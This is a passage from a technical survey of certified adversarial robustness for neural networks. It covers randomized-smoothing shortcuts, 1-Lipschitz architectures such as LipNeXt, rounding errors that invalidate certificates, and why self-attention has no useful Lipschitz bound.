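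### Predicting the vote with a second network

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote. They first run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base classifier and store the vote shares. To make the surrogate, they copy the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these shares from the unmodified image.

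Since the surrogate can be overconfident, Park and colleagues compare it with real votes on a set of calibration images. They choose an offset large enough to correct the overestimate on a chosen share of those images, and subtract it from every later prediction. If q is the surrogate's highest probability and c is the offset, the certified radius is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-c).$$

One forward pass then provides both the label and the radius. On CIFAR-10, this method correctly classified and certified 70.26% of images with a positive radius, compared with 70.88% for 10,000 real votes. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 27.43% and 27.98%.

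Both sides of this comparison use an error rate of 25%, while Cohen and colleagues use 0.1%. The surrogate's error rate is also an average over inputs, so some kinds of image can fail much more often than others. Failure on 25% of inputs is almost as large as the share of Tiny ImageNet images that RRISE classified correctly and certified. Park and colleagues can choose a stricter rate, but that requires a larger offset and gives smaller radii.

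RRISE also does not certify the surrogate, the fast classifier that replaces the smoothed one in use. Its guarantee is that the smoothed classifier would give the same answer throughout the certified ball around an unmodified image. Nothing limits how an attacker's change affects the surrogate's answers. The calibration also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which attacked images do not. RRISE can still estimate how robust a smoothed classifier is on ordinary data.

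RRISE also needs a large initial computation. Collecting 10,000 votes for each of 50,000 training images takes 500 million passes, as many as certifying 50,000 new images with the same number of votes each. Park and colleagues accordingly find that RRISE saves computation only after about 50,000 inputs on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, or about 200,000 when compared with the adaptive methods.

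### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces most certificates with a test that needs little compute, but its guarantee covers attacked inputs. The paper's standard procedure uses 2,000 passes, 50 to choose the label by majority vote and 1,950 to compute the certificate. The new method, ProxC, keeps the 50 passes for the label and adds one pass on a noisy copy of the input. It approves the input if the network's score for the label on that copy is above a threshold.

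The threshold comes from 200 to 500 unlabelled images, for which the defender computes full certificates once. Only images without a full certificate can lead to false approvals, so the defender sets the threshold to make approvals of those images rare. The noise in the test is essential. By the argument behind the smoothing theorem, an attacker who moves the input by r can raise the approval rate only by a limited amount. To keep false approvals under attack below 5%, the defender must keep the rate on clean images below

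$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%.

The total falls by a factor of 39, from 2,000 passes to 51. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5.

| l2 radius | Standard smoothing, 2,000 passes | ProxC, 51 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% |

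The loss grows with the radius because the permitted rate on clean images becomes very small. The rate is 0.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75, and a few hundred calibration images are too few to establish a rate that low. A version with 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image can approve some inputs even at 0.75, and the extra computation happens only once.

ProxC also gives a weaker guarantee than standard smoothing. Standard smoothing limits the chance of a wrong certificate for each input, whereas ProxC limits false approvals to 5% of all inputs on average, so the rate for one class can be higher. At a radius of 0.14, ProxC approves 56.11% of the images, so up to about 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured false-approval rate was 2.29% of all inputs. The guarantee also fails if the distribution of clean inputs changes after calibration,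 for example when a camera moves to a new location.

A defender can recover the lost certificates by running the full procedure on every input that ProxC rejects. This takes an average of 829 passes at a radius of 0.14, a 2.4-fold reduction, but the guarantee still holds only on average. Another variant uses a single noisy pass for both the label and the approval, but its guarantee covers an answer that can change between runs. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one pass and its guarantee is certain, but the best one listed alongside ProxC certifies 41.2% of ImageNet at this radius.

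### Certificates from the shape of a feature space

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses no noise. A pretrained encoder turns the image into a list of features, which are then classified by quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. The classifier treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre and shape, and accounts for how frequent each class is. It chooses the class with the highest score, which depends mainly on the distance to the cloud's centre relative to its spread.

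The classifier's decision boundaries have simple equations, so a certified radius in feature space can be computed from the scores. Suppose that two equally common classes form round clouds of spread 1, with centres 4 apart, and that an input lies between the centres, at distance 1 from the first and 3 from the second. Each score is the negative squared distance to a centre, up to a shared constant, so the scores are −1 and −9 and the margin is 8. Dividing the margin by twice the distance between the centres gives a radius of 1, which is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary halfway between them.

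This radius is valid even if the features are not Gaussian, because it depends only on the classifier's equations. The Gaussian assumption affects how many inputs the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that certified accuracy falls gradually as the true feature distribution departs from a mixture of Gaussians. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of other methods, with little extra computation.

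The hard part is converting a radius in feature space into one for the image. The image radius is the feature radius divided by L, the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. If L is a proven upper bound throughout the region, the guarantee is deterministic, which is stronger than the probabilistic one from smoothing. If L is only an estimate, the encoder may be steeper somewhere nearby and the certificate may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that computing the local constant is intractable for general neural networks. The defender no longer needs to sample, but has to bound L, which smoothing doesn't require.

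## Lipschitz-bounded networks without attention, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Building a Lipschitz bound into a network removes the need to estimate one afterwards. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, so is the whole network, and one forward pass gives both the label and a certified radius of M/√2, where M is the margin. Training then takes most of the work, because it has to keep every layer 1-Lipschitz and still produce useful margins.

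### Why orthogonal weights keep the bound tight

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant when successive layers stretch most in different directions. An orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW is the identity matrix, preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches all directions equally. In a stack of orthogonal layers, the product and the true constant are therefore both 1.

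Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm also makes the product of the norms 1, but leaves the bound loose. In the earlier example, five pairs of layers alternately doubled and halved two coordinates. After the division, each pair shrinks every vector to a quarter of its length, so the ten layers together shrink it by a factor of 1,024. The margins shrink too, but the certificate still uses a Lipschitz constant of 1.

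The ReLU activation function is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases differences between negative numbers. Most networks of this kind instead use MaxMin, which preserves a vector's length because it only sorts the numbers in pairs, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, add that preserving length keeps the training signal from fading as it travels back through many layers.

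### Penalties, parameterizations and manifold optimization

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss. Brau and colleagues trace it to Parseval networks, published in 2017, which use

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2 .$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The penalty adds a few matrix multiplications per layer to each training step. With a suitable step size, it moves a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944 in one step and to 0.995 in the next. But the classification loss pulls the weights in other directions, so they end up only close to orthogonal, and the designer still has to bound each layer's norm. LiResNet, a residual network from 2023, instead penalizes an estimate of the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

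A parameterization gives a firmer guarantee. The optimizer changes an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights that the layer uses. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

$$W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}, \qquad A = \theta - \theta^\top .$$

A is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign), so W is orthogonal for any θ. If A has 0.5 in the upper right corner, −0.5 in the lower left and zeros elsewhere, W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns any skew-symmetric A into an orthogonal matrix.

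Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid inverses and infinite series. Their AOL layers multiply column i of an unrestricted matrix P by

$$D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2},$$

which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. If the columns of P are already perpendicular, the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal, and training tends to bring P close to that state.

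All these formulas run on every forward pass in training, and the backward pass must differentiate through them. Convolutions, which apply one small kernel across the whole image, require more computation. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform must then make each of those matrices orthogonal. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies, although symmetry halves the work. BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, also works frequency by frequency, but it uses the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have few columns, so each matrix to invert is small.

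Manifold optimization instead starts from an orthogonal W and changes the update rule so that W stays orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, the rule is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(W^\top G - G^\top W\big)\Big).$$

The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Each weight update requires one additional matrix exponential, and the forward and backward passes use W as an ordinary matrix.

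### Memory and speed of 1-Lipschitz layers

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, trained seven types of layer in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimizer. They fixed the training time on one A100 GPU instead of the number of epochs, so slower layers saw the data fewer times. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for their medium-sized networks, most of which have about 25 million parameters. The epoch counts come from the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024).

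| Layer | How it limits the weights | Epochs in 2 hours | Clean accuracy after 24 hours | Certified at l2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Residual layer divided by its squared spectral norm | 522 | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| AOL | Rescaled columns | 367 | 73.4% | 61.0% |
| SLL | CPL with AOL's rescaling | 353 | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| SOC | Exponential of a convolution | 201 | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| BCOP | Kernel built from small orthogonal matrices | 94 | 74.0% | 60.5% |
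| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | 70 | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| LOT | Inverse square root at each frequency | 11 | 72.0% | 58.7% |

CPL completed 47 times as many epochs as LOT. SOC had the highest certified accuracy with fewer than half of CPL's epochs, so speed alone doesn't determine the ranking. Prach and colleagues observe that the layers that add their output to their input (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better. The medium networks usually did better than the large ones, because a larger network completes fewer epochs in 24 hours.

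Fourier methods are hard to enlarge because they need so much memory. In the first block of the medium network, a layer has 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, and an ordinary 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 parameters. By Prach and colleagues' formulas, AOL stores about 184,000 numbers for that layer's weights during training, Cayley about 6.3 million, and LOT about 168 million. The large LOT network didn't fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

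Much of this overhead disappears after training, when the designer can compute the weights once and store them. AOL and BCOP then run as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer, and SOC needs about a dozen because it applies the exponential series to each input.

### How the loss trades clean accuracy for margin

With a constant of 1, a certificate at an l2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin above 0.20, and one at 108/255 requires a margin above 0.60. The loss function determines how hard training works for those margins. Brau and colleagues give a common form,

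$$t\cdot\text{CrossEntropy}\Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\Big),\,y\Big),$$

which subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before computing the loss. The vector e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and t is a temperature. Raising t favours wide margins, like lowering τ in Béthune and colleagues' version.

Suppose there are two classes, t is 0.25, and the network classifies one image correctly by a margin of 0.2 and misclassifies another by the same margin. Without an offset, the loss pushes the misclassified image's margin up 2.2 times as strongly as the correct one's. With an offset of 0.6, the ratio is only 1.2, so training increases the margin of an image the network already gets right almost as strongly as it corrects the mistake. The offset therefore makes certificates larger but causes the network to misclassify some images it would otherwise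 get right.

The two versions of Prach and Lampert's architecture differ only in one constant in the loss, which divides the scores by their standard deviation plus that constant. One version has 93.2% clean accuracy but certifies no images at 36/255, while the other has 76.8% clean accuracy and certifies 61.7%. When the constant is zero, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not push the scores far enough apart to certify images.

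Newer losses try to widen margins where doing so helps most. EMMA adjusts the offset for each image according to which rival class is close. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-bounded network has too little capacity to widen every margin, so their logit annealing loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already wide.

The next table shows how differently accuracy changes with radius across CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images. The figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose own network uses manifold optimization and the EMMA loss.

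| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The AOL network is 13.4 points behind the large LipNeXt on clean images but 5.7 points ahead at 108/255. SLL, which uses the same rescaling, also beats LipNeXt at that radius, with 47.1% in Hu and colleagues' comparison and 51.3% in the *Technical Appendix*. Part of AOL's lead at large radii probably comes from its loss function, since Prach and Lampert added the temperature to raise certified accuracy there. The appendix lists 23.7% for AOL at a radius of 1, where Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks reached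 22% in 2019 with 100,000 passes per image.

### Spatial shifts and approximate exponentials in LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues wanted to enlarge their network, LipNeXt, without the computation that orthogonal convolutions require. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, which have no parameters and require no multiplication.

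Each block first adds a learned value for every position, so that the output can depend on where a feature is even though the edges wrap around. The block then mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. Finally, it applies another orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs.

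On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about the features' original positions.

The matrix exponential in the update rule is the other expense. Large networks train with small learning rates, so the matrix A in the exponent is usually small too, and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses

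$$\exp(A) \approx I + A + \tfrac12 A^2$$

when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. It adds one or two more terms for larger matrices, and computes the full exponential above 1. In total, the method adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update.

At the 0.05 threshold, each approximate update can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Over a thousand updates, the stretch in one layer could still reach 0.02%, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch. Without this replacement, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. The program also averages the updates over several steps to stabilise training.

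### ImageNet results and training cost

The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 1 or 2 billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this kind. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii in the table because a network trained for a small radius produces margins too narrow for a large radius. Training times are in minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | 36/255: clean / certified | Radius 1: clean / certified |
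|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's and more than twice its clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, it leads BRONet, which has about 1/23 as many parameters, by 3.6 points. That lead shrinks to 0.5 points when BRONet also trains on generated images.

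Randomized smoothing is still well ahead in accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet at a radius of 1 with 57% clean accuracy, and smoothing with 2,000 passes has since certified 56.08% at a radius of 0.14, or about 36/255. LipNeXt needs only one pass, and its certificates are deterministic. A radius of 36/255 is very small for an ImageNet photograph, since it allows an attacker to change 1,296 of the 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 each, which is less than 1% of them.

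The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes slightly less time per epoch than BRONet, even though it has about twelve times as many parameters. The times are close because LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that H100 processors handle very quickly. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format, so Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, and Hu and colleagues estimate that these take about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

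Equal running times therefore don't mean equal use of computing resources. LipNeXt performs far more operations, and on hardware without fast 16-bit arithmetic it would take much longer. Its weights take up about 2 gigabytes in bfloat16, compared with a third of a gigabyte for BRONet's in 32-bit format, and its optimizer stores four more arrays of the same shape as the weights. Every prediction also runs through the larger network. The 2-billion-parameter version takes twice as long per epoch as the smaller one and gains about one point of certified accuracy at either radius.

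In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 slightly lowered certified accuracy. At a fixed size of 1 billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

### What added data buys

On CIFAR-10, enlarging a network without other changes can lower its certified accuracy. In the earlier table, the large LipNeXt has 3.5 points higher clean accuracy than the small one but 2.6 points lower certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting and remedy it with images from a diffusion model trained to imitate the dataset.

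| CIFAR-10 network trained with generated images | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The generated images raise the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. The choice of layer matters less with these images. Seven older kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network, including LOT and BRO, have certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255.

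The largest LipNeXt's clean accuracy is slightly above the 91.8% average of the adversarially trained l2 models in VanillaBench and 6.8 points below that of the best ordinary model. The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now small, at least for a network that only needs to certify small radii. At a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%, while the most robust model in VanillaBench has 87.3% accuracy under attack at the larger radius of 0.5. LipNeXt may be less robust at such radii, or its certificates may be loose.

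Brau and colleagues cite *On the scalability of certified adversarial robustness with generated data* (Altstidl and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that certified accuracy keeps rising with the number of generated images. In an earlier result from the same group, reported in the *Technical Appendix*, a LOT network of 5 million parameters trained with generated images reached 81.4% clean and 69.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 76.8% and 64.4% for a LOT network of 27 million parameters trained without them.

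Prach and Lampert measured how much real images help by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Extra computation on the same data helped much less.

Generated images seem to help less than real ones. Adding a million of them to the 50,000 real images doubles the data about 4.4 times. At five points per doubling, that would add 22 points, but the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt gained 6.0. Gains should shrink somewhat as accuracy rises, and Prach and Lampert also found diminishing gains when they added generated images without enlarging the network. The 6.0 points also partly reflect data that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, because the researchers who made the images filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

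### When rounding breaks the certificate

Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, can underestimate it and so make certified radii too large. The method multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, a poor starting vector can give successive estimates of 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98, when the true norm is 2. If the program underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 1%, the certified radii are more than 10% too large.

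Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix A with AᵀA, takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and then undoes the squaring. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early overestimates the norm, which makes the certificates smaller but keeps them valid.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier around this method and proved its code correct with Dafny, a language that checks such proofs. They also found errors in an existing certifier, including the one behind the false 98.42% result on handwritten digits. To produce that result, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary network and doubled those in the next. This hardly changes the true Lipschitz constant, but a programming error, unrelated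 to power iteration, made the computed constant far too small. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images that the old program had certified. The old program also certified, at every radius, any input whose class scores were all equal.

Layers that are 1-Lipschitz in theory may also not be in practice. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation can lose orthogonality even with 64-bit numbers. The *Technical Appendix* reports that the published code for another method, ECO, produced layers with Lipschitz constants above 1, and Prach and colleagues left ECO out of their comparison.

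A correct constant still doesn't account for rounding inside the network. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network running on rounded numbers has no Lipschitz constant, because even the tiniest change to the input can make the rounded output jump. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates from the verified program only at radii of about two millionths or less. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%. The verified program certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of them had a differently classified image within that radius.

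Murray's remedy is to require a wider margin:

$$\text{margin} > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}} .$$

L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The added terms bound the rounding error at the input and at any other point within the radius ε. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding them lowered the share of images with a certificate from 46.12% to 18.90%. Certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions, fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. On the other five networks, which classify digits, clothing, handwritten characters and particle-physics data, it fell by between 0.2 and 3.6 points.

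A handwriting classifier with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.16 points of its certificates, so the size of the network doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 loss. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and the bound on that length is 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the handwriting data.

Murray recovered part of the loss by also running each input through the network with 64-bit numbers. The standard method assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which greatly overestimates the values that rounding acts on. The 64-bit run measures those values and how far the 32-bit result deviates for that input. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy from 16.96% to 27.52%, more than half of the way back to 35.95%. It requires a second, slower pass for each input, so Murray intends it for testing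 a model before release.

Lower precision makes the problem worse. Murray's method certifies nothing for networks that run on ordinary 16-bit numbers, and LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which has even fewer significant digits. Processors often add up products at higher precision, which reduces the error, but LipNeXt's certificates include no allowance for rounding. A developer could train in bfloat16 and run the finished network with 64-bit numbers. Murray's networks lost no certificates at that precision, but each prediction would take much longer.

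## Why standard self-attention has no useful Lipschitz bound

LipNeXt reached its ImageNet results without attention. Hu and colleagues left attention out because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Attention is hard to bound because it computes its weights from the input. Depth and normalisation then make the bounds much worse.

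### Tokens, scores and weights

A Transformer represents its input as a sequence of n tokens, each a list of numbers. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token.

Self-attention multiplies every token xᵢ by three learned matrices, which gives a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xᵢ and a value W_V xᵢ. The score zᵢⱼ measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values:

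$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\,W_V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z_{ik}}}, \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

Here m is the number of entries in a query. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their combination A = W_QᵀW_K/√m, so zᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀAxⱼ. Most attention layers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

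A linear layer's matrix is fixed after training, so its spectral norm bounds how much any change in the input can change the output. In attention, the weights Pᵢⱼ replace that matrix, but they depend on the tokens. Moving one token changes both the values and the weights used to average them, and the change in the weights affects the output more when the other tokens are large and far apart.

### A slope with no upper limit

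Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this effect has no upper limit. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all the learned weights equal 1, so that each score is just the product xᵢxⱼ. If the first token is zero, all its scores are zero, every token gets the weight 1/n, and the output is the plain average. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is then

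$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \frac{1}{n} .$$

Suppose the three tokens are 0, s and −s. Moving the first token from 0 to a small number t changes its scores for the other two from 0 to ts and −ts. Their weights move from 1/3 to about (1 + ts)/3 and (1 − ts)/3. Multiplying these weights by the values s and −s adds 2s²t/3 to the output, and the first token's own value adds t/3. The slope is therefore

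$$\frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3},$$

which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. For any proposed Lipschitz constant, a large enough s gives a steeper slope. The full proof covers tokens with any number of entries, layers with several heads and every lₚ norm. Kim and colleagues also show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't solve the problem.

The output rises steeply only over a short range, however. With s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises its output from 0 to 5.8. When the token reaches 0.5, its output is 9.9 and the slope has fallen to 0.75, because nearly all the weight is now on the token with value 10. The output is a weighted average of the three tokens, so it can never exceed 10.

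### Bounded tokens and the square root of the length

Limiting the size of the tokens restores a bound, because the slope of attention varies continuously with the tokens and a continuous function has a maximum on a closed, bounded set. Kim and colleagues warn that this bound depends on the permitted range. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to cross-attention, where the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, if both sequences have fixed lengths.

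Real Transformers do limit the tokens that enter attention, because a normalisation layer rescales each one first. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore asked how steep attention can be when no token is longer than R. They proved that for a single head

$$L \;\le\; \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}\,,$$

where the norms of the matrices are spectral norms. For a given R, the bound grows as the square root of the sequence length n. Text generators use masked attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The masked bound has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, so it grows at the same rate.

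The square root appears when many tokens attend to the same one. Suppose that a sequence has 197 tokens, that W_V leaves vectors unchanged, and that 196 of the tokens put almost all their weight on the remaining one. If that token moves by a distance of 1, 196 outputs each move by about 1, and together they form a change of length √196, or 14. Castin and colleagues prove that such arrangements exist. With this W_V, the largest slope is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as

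$$n \le 1 + e^{2\gamma R^2},$$

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In BERT and GPT-2, two well-known language models, they found that γR² is between about 100 and 1,000 on real text. Even the lower figure allows for more than 10⁸⁶ tokens, so no realistic sequence breaks the condition. By contrast, if all the tokens in a sequence are identical, the slope at that input is exactly 1 at any length.

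### Very long sequences

The bound can't keep growing as √n forever. If no token is longer than R, every score lies between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so one token's weight can be at most e^(2‖A‖R²) times another's. Once the sequence is much longer than that ratio, no single token can take most of the weight. Castin and colleagues give a second bound for this case, which doesn't depend on n:

$$L \;\le\; \|W_V\|\,\big(1 + 3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2} .$$

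If ‖W_V‖ and ‖A‖R² are both 1, the length-independent bound is about 30. But if ‖A‖R² is 100, it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹, while the square-root bound for 100 tokens is about 3,500. Castin and colleagues found arrangements of one token against a huge cluster of others where the slope of attention also grows exponentially with R², so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. These arrangements need about e^(2γR²) tokens, however, so the square-root bound is the relevant one for the sequences that BERT and GPT-2 process.

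They also studied the case where all the tokens grow while their number stays fixed. For almost every arrangement, the softmax eventually puts all the weight for each output on a single token, and the slope settles at or below ‖W_V‖√n instead of growing with R². The tokens 0, s and −s are an exception, because the zero token gives every token the same score at any s. Real attention usually spreads its weight over several tokens, so Castin and colleagues call this limit an oversimplified model. Computing the weights differently can also remove the dependence on length, as *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves for one modified form of attention.

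### Slopes measured on text

Castin and colleagues measured the slope of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. They took ten passages for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens and ran each one through the model up to the chosen layer. They estimated that layer's slope at each input by power iteration.

In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the sequence length. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies the slope by about 1.4, while the square-root rate would double it. In the trained GPT-2, the slope could grow faster than the square root of the length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. The trained GPT-2 has learned position information that makes the size of its tokens depend on the sequence length, so R changes with n.

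To test the worst case, Castin and colleagues built token sequences by hand, with one token at one end of a line and all the others together at a second point. The slope grew as √n. For the BERT models, the constructed tokens were as large as those from real text, with a typical length of 15.5 or 21.5. For the untrained GPT-2, they needed a length of 100 instead of 27.7, because smaller tokens gave slower growth. The experiment confirms the rate in the theorem, but it doesn't show that any real sentence produces such tokens inside a model.

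### Twelve layers in a row

A common vision Transformer cuts a photograph into 196 patches and adds one token for the classification, which makes 197. If every token has length at most 1 and the norms of W_V and A are both 1, the square-root bound for one attention layer is

$$\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{4 \times 197 + 1 + 197} = \sqrt{3 \times 986} \approx 54 .$$

Transformers add the output of each attention layer to its input. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a residual layer by 1 plus the constant of the added part, which gives at most 55 here. Multiplying the bounds for twelve of these layers gives about 10²¹. With the margin of 0.6 from the earlier example, the certified radius in token space is about 5 × 10⁻²².

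The residual connection makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds hard to keep small, even if the layers have much smaller constants. To keep the product over twelve layers below 10, the function that each layer adds to its input must have a Lipschitz constant below about 0.21.

This calculation is much simpler than a real Transformer, and most of what it leaves out would raise the bound:

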